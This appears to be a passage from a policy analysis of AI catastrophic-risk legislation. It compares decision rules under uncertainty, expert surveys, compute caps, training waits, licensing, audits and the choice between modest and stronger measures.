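*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) tested how changing the weights changes the chosen policy. It studied three harms from generative AI in the media (political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism), so its results are not direct evidence about catastrophe.

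The researchers started with short stories that a language model had written about each harm in the United States about five years from now. Members of the public had suggested measures against the harms in an earlier study. For each package of measures, a model rewrote the stories as if the package were in force. A model then rated how severe and widespread the harm was before and after, on five-point scales. The formula for a package's total score was

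score = α × fall in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

The four researchers rated the costs, and the support scores came from members of the public. A genetic algorithm searched for packages with high scores. It started with random packages, then repeatedly combined parts of the better ones and made occasional random changes.

| Weights on harm, cost and public support | Average number of measures | Average fall in severity |
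|---|---|---|
| 34 / 33 / 33 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 11 | 1.76 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 7 | 1.73 |
| 25 / 25 / 50 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 25 / 50 / 25 | 2 | 1.42 |

The number of measures selected depended heavily on the weights. With equal weights, the final package usually contained a single measure, and with all the weight on harm it contained 11. But three well-chosen measures achieved about 95 percent of the improvement from 11. Some measures also did well under many different weights. A requirement that technology companies be open about how they collect and use data, for example, appeared in 69 percent of the final packages against political manipulation.

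Short lists rank higher partly because of the formula. Each extra measure adds to the cost, but public support is averaged over the package, so adding a second, equally popular measure doesn't raise the support score. Equal weights therefore don't make the result neutral between short and long lists.

When cost had no weight, the search selected at least one measure that the researchers considered legally or technically impossible in two-thirds of runs, such as labelling every AI-generated post on social media. The researchers recommend removing such measures before the search, so that they are ruled out instead of being treated as very costly.

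The study may also count political viability twice. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their cost scale combines legal, political and technical viability, and they describe the public's ratings as a measure of political viability. An unpopular policy could lose points on both.

These are perceived falls in severity, and nobody knows how well they match real effects. The model's severity ratings tracked people's average ratings fairly well (correlation 0.79), but in one of the data sets behind the model, individual raters barely agreed, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The gap between 1.67 and 1.76 could easily be noise. The finding that the choice depends heavily on the weights is much more reliable, because it would hold even if every rating were somewhat wrong.

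### Choosing without probabilities

All the methods so far need an estimate of the chance that alignment is hard, or at least a view about whether that chance is above or below a threshold. Some decision theorists think that people who can't defend an estimate shouldn't use one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) sets out the two best-known alternatives.

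The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice for the situation that proves true. For the three bills, the regrets in percentage points are as follows.

| Option | Regret if alignment is easy | Regret if alignment is hard | Largest regret |
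|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Modest | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Minimax regret selects the moderate option, which can never be more than 0.4 points worse than the best choice.

The option that maximin favors depends on whether the lawmaker counts the cut in risk or the risk that remains. It favors the modest option if the cut counts, because that option guarantees 0.9 points in either case, and the strict option if the remaining risk counts. Suppose the risk starts at 5 percent if alignment is easy and 60 percent if it is hard. The hard case is then the worst case for every option, and the strict option leaves the least risk there, 58 percent compared with 58.4 and 59.1 for the others. Regret is the same on either measure because the starting risk cancels out. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, count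 this as an advantage of minimax regret, since a single disastrous scenario can otherwise determine the choice even if the choice hardly affects that scenario.

Maximin can also make evidence irrelevant. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well people are doing under the current policy and how many would prefer a new one, but not how much they would gain or lose. The new policy could still turn out worse, so maximin keeps the current one no matter how many people want to change. Minimax regret adopts the new policy if a large enough share of people prefer it. A legislature that used maximin would reject every AI law with even a small chance of backfiring.

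If the lawmaker can divide resources, the minimax-regret choice is often a mixture. Manski shows this for a health service that can give some patients one treatment and the rest another. For the bills, suppose a donor can split money between campaigns and each campaign's chance of success rises in proportion to its share of the money. Giving 27 percent to the strict option and 73 percent to the moderate one then lowers the largest regret from 0.4 points to 0.29. The assumption of proportionality is doubtful if a bill needs a minimum level of support to get a vote.

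### Do worst-case rules ignore probability?

Critics usually object that these rules don't account for how likely each case is. Even if there were only a 1 percent chance that alignment is hard, the moderate bill would still rank first under minimax regret, although the modest one would have a larger expected cut (0.9 points against 0.81). The loss is small here because the rule limits it, but it can be much larger if someone also refuses to use probabilities for adoption.

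In that case, the lawmaker has to consider the possibility that alignment is hard, the strict bill would pass and the moderate one would fail. Choosing the moderate bill would then cause 40 points of regret. Choosing the strict bill can never cause more than 4 points, which happens if it fails and the moderate one would have passed. Minimax regret now selects the strict bill, and would do so even if that bill had a one in a million chance of passing. The rule gave a sensible answer earlier only because the expected cuts already included the chances of adoption.

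Anderson and Zachary add that avoiding arbitrary probabilities often means relying on an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, at most two scenarios determine the answer when a planner is choosing a single number, such as the length of a pause, no matter how many scenarios the planner considers. If either of those two is extreme or badly described, the other scenarios don't offset it.

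Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change which option minimax regret ranks first. Suppose an advocate proposes a halt with a 5 percent chance of adoption, which would cut risk by 52 points if alignment is hard and do nothing if it is easy. Its expected cuts are 2.6 points and zero. The moderate bill's largest regret rises from 0.4 to 1.0, because it now falls further short of the best option in the hard case. The strict bill's stays at 0.8, and the halt's is 0.9. The strict bill therefore replaces the moderate bill as the top-ranked option, although neither bill's effects have changed. Britain's electricity network planners use minimax regret to help choose projects, and Anderson and Zachary warn that companies could manipulate such a process by putting forward projects they don't expect to win.

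A compromise is to accept a range of probabilities and guard against the worst one within it. A lawmaker who is confident only that the chance of hard alignment is between 20 and 50 percent can choose the moderate bill, which is best throughout that range. If the range is 50 to 80 percent, the strict bill's largest regret is 0.15 points and the moderate bill's is 0.18. The strict bill is slightly better by this test, but the difference is small enough that the lawmaker could reasonably choose on other grounds.

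### Testing options against many futures

Two cases cannot represent everything that is uncertain. In robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed around 2000, analysts use computers to test each option against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for options that do acceptably well in most of them.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an early study of climate policy in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two. They modelled how people decide to use energy, set a plausible range for each uncertain number, and searched for combinations of values to represent the full range, which gave them 1,611. They then identified the five factors that mattered most, calculated each policy's regret as those factors varied, and looked for the conditions under which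 each policy did well. They found that using both policies can beat the tax alone if people's preferences differ and either the technology gets cheaper with scale or people learn about it by using it. Finally, they searched for futures in which the recommendation fails.

A small version of this analysis could compare the three bills across 18 futures. These combine easy or hard alignment with a 2, 5 or 10 percent chance of adoption for the strict bill and a 20, 40 or 60 percent chance for the moderate bill. The modest bill's chance stays at 90 percent. If regret of up to 0.5 points is acceptable, the moderate bill is acceptable in 14 futures, the modest bill in 10 and the strict bill in 7.

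The pattern of failures is more useful than the count. Alignment is hard in all four futures where the moderate bill fails, and in three of them the strict bill has a 10 percent chance. So before committing to the moderate bill, the lawmaker should find out whether the strict one could reach 10 percent. The method's developers intend it to be used this way. Lempert and colleagues, quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad, say that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider and doesn't determine the best strategy.

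Mogensen and Thorstad raise two doubts about using this method to make the final choice. The first is that it may rely on hidden probabilities. Counting 14 futures out of 18 treats all 18 as equally likely, which implies a 50 percent chance that alignment is hard. If hard cases made up more than about 82 percent of the list, with the same mix of adoption chances, the strict bill would rank higher.

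The other doubt is whether "good enough" should be the standard. They found no guidance on how small a regret has to be to count as good enough. If the limit is 0.3 points instead of 0.5, the moderate and modest bills tie at 10 futures each. The count also ignores how badly an option fails. Across the 18 futures, the moderate bill's largest regret is 3.2 points and the strict bill's is 1.6, so minimax regret would favour the strict bill.

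Climate researchers now use the approach when whole models disagree. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across several models of the economy and climate without deciding how likely each model is to be right. The result favours faster cuts in emissions.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI, though less formally. They argue that the United States should prioritize measures that avoid disaster whatever course advanced AI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. They present this as an alternative to both winning the AI race and slowing it down. That makes the strategy easier to adopt, but it could leave out the measures that would help most if alignment is hard.

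### No-regret measures and insurance

Governments have to prepare for AI emergencies as well as try to prevent them. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without predicting which one will happen. They mention Britain's pandemic planning as a warning. A flu pandemic was at the top of the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease, such as Covid-19, that people could spread without symptoms.

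The researchers collected just under 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats, and AI-enabled cyber threats. Within each class, they varied three features, including whether someone intends the harm and whether the AI acts without human approval. This gives eight combinations per class and reduces the chance that one familiar kind of scenario dominates the set. In an older US planning exercise, 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

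They then listed 65 capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. For each scenario, raters judge whether the capability applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. The same ratings can support different decision rules:

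- A no-regret rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least partly effective and its side effects aren't severe.
- An insurance rule counts only the worst scenarios, and only capabilities that help and have no substitute.

"No-regret" is used more loosely here than "regret" is in minimax regret, because a capability can be called no-regret without being compared with the best alternative. Of the three bills in the example, the modest one is closest to a no-regret measure, since it cuts risk by a point in either case, and the strict one is closest to insurance.

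In a pilot covering 13 of the 65 capabilities, two kinds of coordination, getting government institutions to act and organising a joint international response, came near the top under most ranking rules. When only decisive capabilities counted, cutting off deployed systems came first, qualifying in 32 percent of scenarios, while getting institutions to act qualified in only 4 percent. Four capabilities, all of them ways of cutting off AI systems or what they run on, were useful in scenarios that threatened human existence but not in lesser global catastrophes. The other nine were useful in both.

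In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. A government with only the nine widely useful ones would lack at least three of those 12, and its response would fail by the raters' definition. The nine no-regret capabilities are therefore a good first purchase, but if loss of control is the main worry, a government would need insurance capabilities as well. All but one of the 13 usually needed preparation before the crisis.

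Mengesha and colleagues describe their results as illustrative. They rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and a full assessment would take thousands of judgments. They didn't weight the scenarios, but their choice of which ones to include still affects the ranking. The ratings also omit the cost of building each capability and whether a legislature would fund it, so a government would need to add both before setting a budget.

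### False precision

A ranking can be much less reliable than it looks, because it can depend on differences that no political forecaster can reliably detect, such as that between a 5 percent and an 8 percent chance of adoption. If the strict bill's chance of adoption were 6 percent instead of 5, its largest regret would be 0.78 points and the moderate bill's would be 0.80, so the strict bill would rank first under minimax regret. Expected value is a little less sensitive to this estimate. With a 30 percent chance that alignment is hard, the strict bill overtakes the moderate one when its chance of adoption reaches 7.8 percent.

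Manski calls reporting exact predictions on weak grounds "incredible certitude". He argues that stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less believable, so analysts should begin with an estimate they can defend, even if it is only a range.

A range of probabilities can sometimes be enough to rank the options. Suppose three research teams use different methods to estimate the chance that alignment is hard. The first can defend only a range of 10 to 60 percent, the second 20 to 80 percent, and the third 30 to 90 percent. If all three are right, the chance must be between 30 and 60 percent. Manski uses the same reasoning to combine evidence from different groups of patients. Averaging the midpoints would give about 48 percent, which sounds more exact but hides the teams' uncertainty. The range of 30 to 60 percent is wide, but it lies entirely within the band where the moderate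 bill has the largest expected cut.

The conclusion depends on all three teams being right. If the first team's range is wrong and the other two are right, the chance could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent, and the strict bill could again be the best choice. The lawmaker would therefore learn more from checking the first team's work than from asking a fourth team for its best guess.

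## Which measures combine risk reduction with a real chance of adoption?

To rank real bills, a lawmaker needs to estimate how much each would reduce the risk and how likely it is to pass. Nobody has measured either for AI policy, so the closest substitute is to ask many experts in a structured way.

### What expert panels expect

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a RAND study in which 24 US specialists in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of measures. They considered how desirable and feasible each category was, and whether it would give developers a reason to make a catastrophe less likely. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts rate items anonymously, see how others answered and why, and then rate them again. It ran for three rounds in January and February 2025.

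The panel was unsure about most of the categories. Voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks did best. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors did worst. The panel grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely in the next five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on measures that don't need the federal government. They also recommend legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from lawsuits when they look for flaws in a company's models.

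An expert might give mandatory audits a low overall rating either because they doubt audits would work or because they doubt Congress would pass them, and the rating alone doesn't show which. Multiplying it by the chance of adoption could therefore count feasibility twice.

Feasibility ratings also go out of date. In June 2026 Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that transparency laws and export controls had "felt like all that was possible". Five months later he was asking for a law that would let the government block training runs. The RAND panel has been right so far, since the new laws have come from states and the new audits are voluntary. But it met before AI companies began asking for limits and before the Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

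*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study, run with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would, by late 2030, cause a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance if organisations and governments carried on as they were.

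When the experts then assumed that organisations adopted "pragmatic mitigations", their estimate for misalignment fell by 8 percentage points to 9 percent. But the estimates for all 24 risks stayed at 5 percent or more, and five stayed above 10 percent, including those for dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power.

These figures can't be taken at face value. If the 24 risks were independent, even the lower set of estimates would imply at least a 78 percent chance of one or more catastrophes within five years. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but probably still higher than most of the experts would accept if asked directly. The threshold for a catastrophe is also low, since a single very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

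The drop from 17 to 9 percent is more informative than either number alone, because the same people made both estimates and some of their biases should cancel out. It suggests that experts think ordinary measures could remove much of the risk from misalignment. A lawmaker can't use it to choose among those measures, because the experts rated them together.

### Three ways to slow AI down

Most of the ambitious proposals under discussion involve pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, divides them into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, mainly compute, used to build better models. Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they continue. Speed limits cap progress in a given period. He thinks a lasting policy would use all three in sequence.

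Leicht argues that pacing could appeal to people who dislike safety regulation. A rule can slow developers without telling them how to build their models, and the extra time helps cyberdefenders and legislators keep up. Technology optimists mostly fear that the government will take over the industry. Politicians are most likely to do that if progress suddenly alarms them, so a moderate limit now might prevent a later crackdown.

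Leicht also expects American politicians to try to slow AI soon, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a good way to do it by then, he thinks they will use a crude one, such as shutting down a lab or two. This is hard to reconcile with the president's statement that he won't allow a slowdown, but Leicht is predicting what politicians will do once the speed of progress frightens them. Someone who shares his view should care less about whether a proposal can pass today and more about whether it will be ready when politicians want it.

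### Limits on compute

The simplest input limit is a temporary pause. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, August 2026) proposes this as the first of four options. It would ban improvements to the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the ban by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Inspectors would only have to check that no chips were doing anything else.

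That version of the pause leaves no compute for safety research. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause removed 55 points of risk when research compute moved to safety, but only 12 points when it all went to customers. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Amodei opposes a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

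The AI Futures Project's second option lets research continue on a small scale. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving no more than 5 percent for everything else. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that a company passing off capability research as safety research would be helping its competitors.

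Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest directly capping the share of compute that companies use for capability research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by about a year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In their example, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute in capability research. If its total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 15 percent of the total will match the amount it originally used for that research after about 12 or 13 months. A cap on the share therefore allows more research compute every month unless the regulator keeps lowering it.

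Today's customers would gain from the change. In a slightly looser version that Larsen and Dean illustrate, capability research falls to 19 percent of compute and the customers' share rises from 19 to 51 percent. The main drawback is that future models would be delayed, which would hurt investors and anyone those models would have helped.

To enforce the cap, an auditor needs reliable accounts of how a company uses its chips. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job, classify it as capability research or something else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. They argue that almost any pacing rule needs accounts like these, because a company could otherwise use chips that nobody knows about to break the rule.

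The cap's weakest point is deciding which work it covers. Larsen and Dean would include any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This makes cheating harder, but it puts some useful alignment research under the cap, and they admit that many cases are borderline.

Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, is sceptical of letting AI improve itself, which Leicht reads as a similar preference for building products. An alliance between them and people who fear extinction would be unusually broad. But it might not survive a detailed bill, and Leicht warns that companies could game the limits fairly easily.

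California may be the first to test a cap on the share of compute that AI developers use for research. In December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would impose such a cap on the largest developers from April 2027. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage. It covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

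In *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and hope, "quite optimistically", that it could gain a year or so. They advised one of its sponsors, which makes the flaws they list more convincing. Independent checks of the compute accounts would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, each developer could choose how to measure its compute. Models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations are exempt, and companies might be able to do much of their research with those.

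### Limits on using AI to build AI

Another approach is to restrict which models can do AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If each new model immediately speeds up work on the next, progress could become too fast for anyone to check.

Under the AI Futures Project's third option, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has already adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, during which it can use a new model for safety and security work but not to make later models more capable. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

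A 14-day wait per model generation would add very little delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that once AI can improve itself, it takes six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because the previous model keeps working during each wait.

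The longer wait risks letting rivals catch up. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post for investors. A series of waits long enough to matter could therefore use up the whole lead. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less advanced models to copy or steal. This would help the lead last longer, but it would still be limited.

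Enforcement depends on knowing which model did which work, so inspectors would need detailed records of how a company's own staff and AI agents use its models. The weakest point is that companies could find substitutes for the restricted models. Lifland and colleagues warn that a new model small enough to be exempt from SB 27 might already outperform the older, larger models allowed after a wait of several months. A start-up could also use the newest models for AI research and pass on what it learned.

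### Permission to train

Amodei's plan goes well beyond the waiting period. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would check the most capable models for biological, cyber and national security threats and for loss of control. The government could then block a company from releasing or even training a model. Models could pass set capability levels only if their safety and security had improved to match.

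In a second post, also titled *AI* (2026), Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train" and notes that it got less attention than the waiting period. He explains that Amodei prefers capability thresholds over compute limits because thresholds reward developers for making models safer. Chip makers should also find these thresholds easier to accept, since they don't directly reduce demand for chips.

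Nobody can test a model before it exists, so an agency deciding whether to allow a training run would have to predict what the model will be able to do, or stop the run partway through to test it. The agency would also have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, which is much harder than checking how many chips a company used.

The plan's political record is poor. California's SB 1047 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the state block only a model's release, and neither ban became law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders published a similar essay on the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh points out that they did not say who would enforce the limits.

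Companies that expect the government to intervene anyway may prefer written rules. The Commerce Department has already forced Anthropic to take two models offline, though no law sets out when it may do so. Amodei wants a defined procedure so that such decisions aren't arbitrary or secret.

The AI Futures Project's last option is a cap on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the law might require less than a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system in principle because it lets companies find the cheapest way to be safe. Companies would have a reason to agree on a safer type of algorithm even if it were ten times less efficient.

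But if three companies each stayed at the limit of 1 percent risk a month for two years, and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 52 percent. A lower cap would need assessors who could tell a monthly risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent, but respected forecasters currently disagree about the total risk by a factor of a hundred or more. Lifland and colleagues accept that the assessments would be subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

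Amodei thinks that, with the right choices, the risks can become very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that reducing them that far would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. On that view, the domestic measures are useful mainly because they allow time to negotiate one.

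### Auditing a few companies well

Rules could also require developers to disclose more without requiring them to slow down. Amodei would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, because a model can be stolen or get out of control before its release. He would also place outside evaluators inside the companies, with the same access as employees. Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily and now works with METR. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of AI companies signed, advocates similar steps.

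In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Brundage complains that SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety policy but not a good one, and that nobody outside a company has to check whether it follows the policy. He wants audits to fill this gap, but there are too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of companies for every kind of risk. He would therefore limit audits to the top few dozen companies at most and concentrate on the worst dangers. His priority is to make sure that, for example, the seventh most capable company is managing its biggest risks, and he accepts that the seventieth won't be covered.

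Brundage runs an organisation that promotes AI auditing, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his reasoning is sound if shallow audits find very little. If there are 210 qualified auditors and a thorough audit takes 30 people, they can examine seven companies properly, or send three people to each of 70 companies and probably miss anything a company wants to hide. At an assumed $500,000 a person, the seven thorough audits would cost $105 million a year, about as much as the Great American AI Act would authorise for CAISI.

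The list would have to grow, because more efficient algorithms will let smaller companies match today's best models within a few years. The measure therefore needs to include training new auditors.

Audits are weakest when a bad result has no consequences. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors are effective because the government backs them with serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can publish a worrying report if the contract allows it, but can't make the company stop. Mandatory audits would be stronger, but the RAND panel placed them among the least promising options. As a middle option, a state could first require companies to publish each auditor's findings along with the company's response.

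### Money for alignment research

Public funding for alignment research needs no inspectors and doesn't slow any company. Government testing already has some support from the Trump administration and Congress, but turning that into support for alignment research would be a further step.

The weakness of funding safety research is that the money might not achieve much. Brundage describes much of this research as small-scale and underfunded, and says that companies often hinder it by keeping information private. A grant can pay for researchers and chips, but it can't give the researchers access to the most capable models. Funding would probably achieve more if combined with a rule that gives outside researchers that access or requires companies to publish their safety work.

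Results are also hard to check. An agency can confirm that a team spent its grant and published papers, but not that the next model is less likely to escape control. Prizes for finding planted flaws in a model would be easier to judge.

### Are the companies writing their own rules?

Many critics suspect the AI companies' motives. "Regulatory capture" happens when a company that can't repeal a law gains control of the officials who enforce it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests AI companies may want rules that would similarly protect them from new competitors.

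The suspicion comes from both left and right. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, reports that Sacks asks why companies need the government's permission to slow down.

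Anthropic's own behaviour helps to answer Sacks. It adopted a 14-day wait on its own, but the common rule Amodei wants would require a wait four to six times as long. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace with rivals. Companies can slow down without permission, but they will slow down much less if their rivals don't have to.

The worry about new competitors is harder to dismiss, because a challenger would come under the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders, which would already have compliance departments. Ordinary start-ups would be exempt, since Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and SB 27 only to those that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research.

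A rule can be good even if a company wants it for selfish reasons, so it is more useful to look at what the rule would let the company do. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking only protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Lawmakers could reduce the remaining danger by having the agency choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, so that no company hires its own auditor.

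### Comparing the measures

The table starts from the lawmaker's 20 percent risk of catastrophe. The second column gives the fall in risk if a measure is adopted, enforced and kept, and the last gives the chance that Congress or California adopts it by the end of 2028. Each entry has a letter for what it rests on:

- **E**: a survey, a public proposal or the fate of similar laws. Where the entry is a percentage, the evidence supports only its rough size.
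- **M**: a published model or estimate that depends heavily on its assumptions.
- **J**: judgment alone.

| Measure | Fall in risk | Main cost | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure incentives and safe harbours | 0.3 pp (J) | A few million dollars a year (J) | 60% (E) |
| Risk assessments that cover internal models | 0.5 pp (J) | Staff time (J) | 45% (E) |
| More public money for testing and alignment research | 1 pp (J) | $100 million to $1 billion a year (E) | 40% (E) |
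| Mandatory audits of about seven developers | 1.5 pp (J) | About $105 million a year (J) | 30% (J) |
| Audited compute accounts | 0.5 pp (J) | Logging systems and auditors (J) | 25% (J) |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before new models do AI research | 1 pp (J) | Up to 18 months of delay over six generations (M) | 15% (J) |
| Capability research capped at 15% of compute | 3 pp (J) | About a year of delay (M) | 10% (J) |
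| Government power to block training | 4 pp (J) | Depends on how often it is used (J) | 7% (E) |
| AI research only with models at least nine months old | 1.5 pp (J) | Several months of delay (J) | 5% (J) |
| Temporary pause, with all compute serving customers | 1 pp (J) | No better models while it lasts (E) | 5% (J) |
| Monthly cap on risk | Anything from a 1 pp rise to a 4 pp fall (J) | Delay with no fixed limit (M) | 2% (J) |

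Every estimate of risk reduction is a judgment. Gan's model implies a much larger benefit from moving compute into safety research, but its main version leaves out foreign rivals, and Larsen and Dean expect a year's delay to be too short. The adoption estimates are slightly better supported because they draw on what happened to earlier bills in California and New York, though California's record may be a weaker guide once a new governor takes office in January 2027.

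Multiplying the fall in risk by the chance of adoption puts audits first, at 0.45 points, followed by research funding at 0.40, the compute cap at 0.30 and the power to block training at 0.28. These figures are too close to settle the order. If the cap's chance of adoption were 15 percent instead of 10, it would score the same as audits. Compute accounts score much lower, at about 0.13 points, but only because the table treats each measure separately, and a regulator couldn't enforce the cap without them.

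## Should policymakers take a modest measure now or hold out for a stronger one?

A legislator may have the votes to require audits of AI developers but not to make them slow down. Some allies will want to pass the audit requirement now. Others will argue that a weak law would let Congress move on to other subjects, so it is better to hold out for a stronger one.

Suppose the modest measure cuts the risk by *m* percentage points now, and a strong one would later cut it by a further *S* points. The strong measure's chance of adoption is *q* if the legislator refuses the modest one and *r* if they accept it. Accepting gives an expected cut of m + rS, and refusing gives qS, so accepting is better if

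m > (q − r) × S

If the modest measure is worth 2 points (*m*) and the strong one 20 (*S*), the legislator should accept the modest measure unless doing so lowers the strong one's chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points. If that chance starts at 25 percent, the legislator should accept a drop to 18 percent but not to 12.

Holding out for a measure that is unlikely to be adopted is rarely worthwhile, because taking a modest measure now can at most eliminate that small chance. The lawmaker's international halt would cut the risk by 15 points but has a 2 percent chance of adoption, so its expected reduction is 0.3 points. The reporting duty has an expected reduction of 0.5 points, so the lawmaker should take it even if it ruled out the halt. Crowding out matters more when the stronger measure has a better chance. If the licensing rule, which cuts the risk by 4 points, has a 35 percent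 chance, the reporting duty does more harm than good once it lowers that chance by more than 12.5 percentage points.

People who oppose modest measures usually estimate the benefits differently. Someone who thinks only a halt can work might estimate that a halt would reduce the risk by 60 percentage points (*S*) and the modest measure by a tenth of a point (*m*). They should then refuse the modest measure if accepting it would lower the chance of a halt by even a fifth of a point.

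Two changes to the assumptions make accepting less attractive:

- If the strong measure would replace the modest one instead of adding to it, the modest one helps only when the strong one never arrives. The condition becomes m(1 − r) > (q − r)S. With *r* at 15 percent, the limit falls from 10 points to 8.5.
- If merely proposing the modest measure weakens support for the strong one, the damage happens even when the modest measure fails. With a 40 percent chance of passing, its expected cut is 0.8 points and the limit is 4 points.

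### Do modest measures help or hinder stronger ones?

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the best-known example of a modest measure that led to stronger ones. Its members first agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals damaging the ozone layer, by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the rich countries moved their deadline forward to 1996. The treaty made these changes easier by requiring regular scientific reviews and letting a large majority tighten existing limits without a new round of ratification.

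Other developments also helped bring about the CFC phase-out. By 1988 scientists had firmly tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. Countries might therefore have agreed on a phase-out a few years later even if they had refused the weak deal. AI companies, by contrast, have no obvious substitute to sell in place of more capable models.

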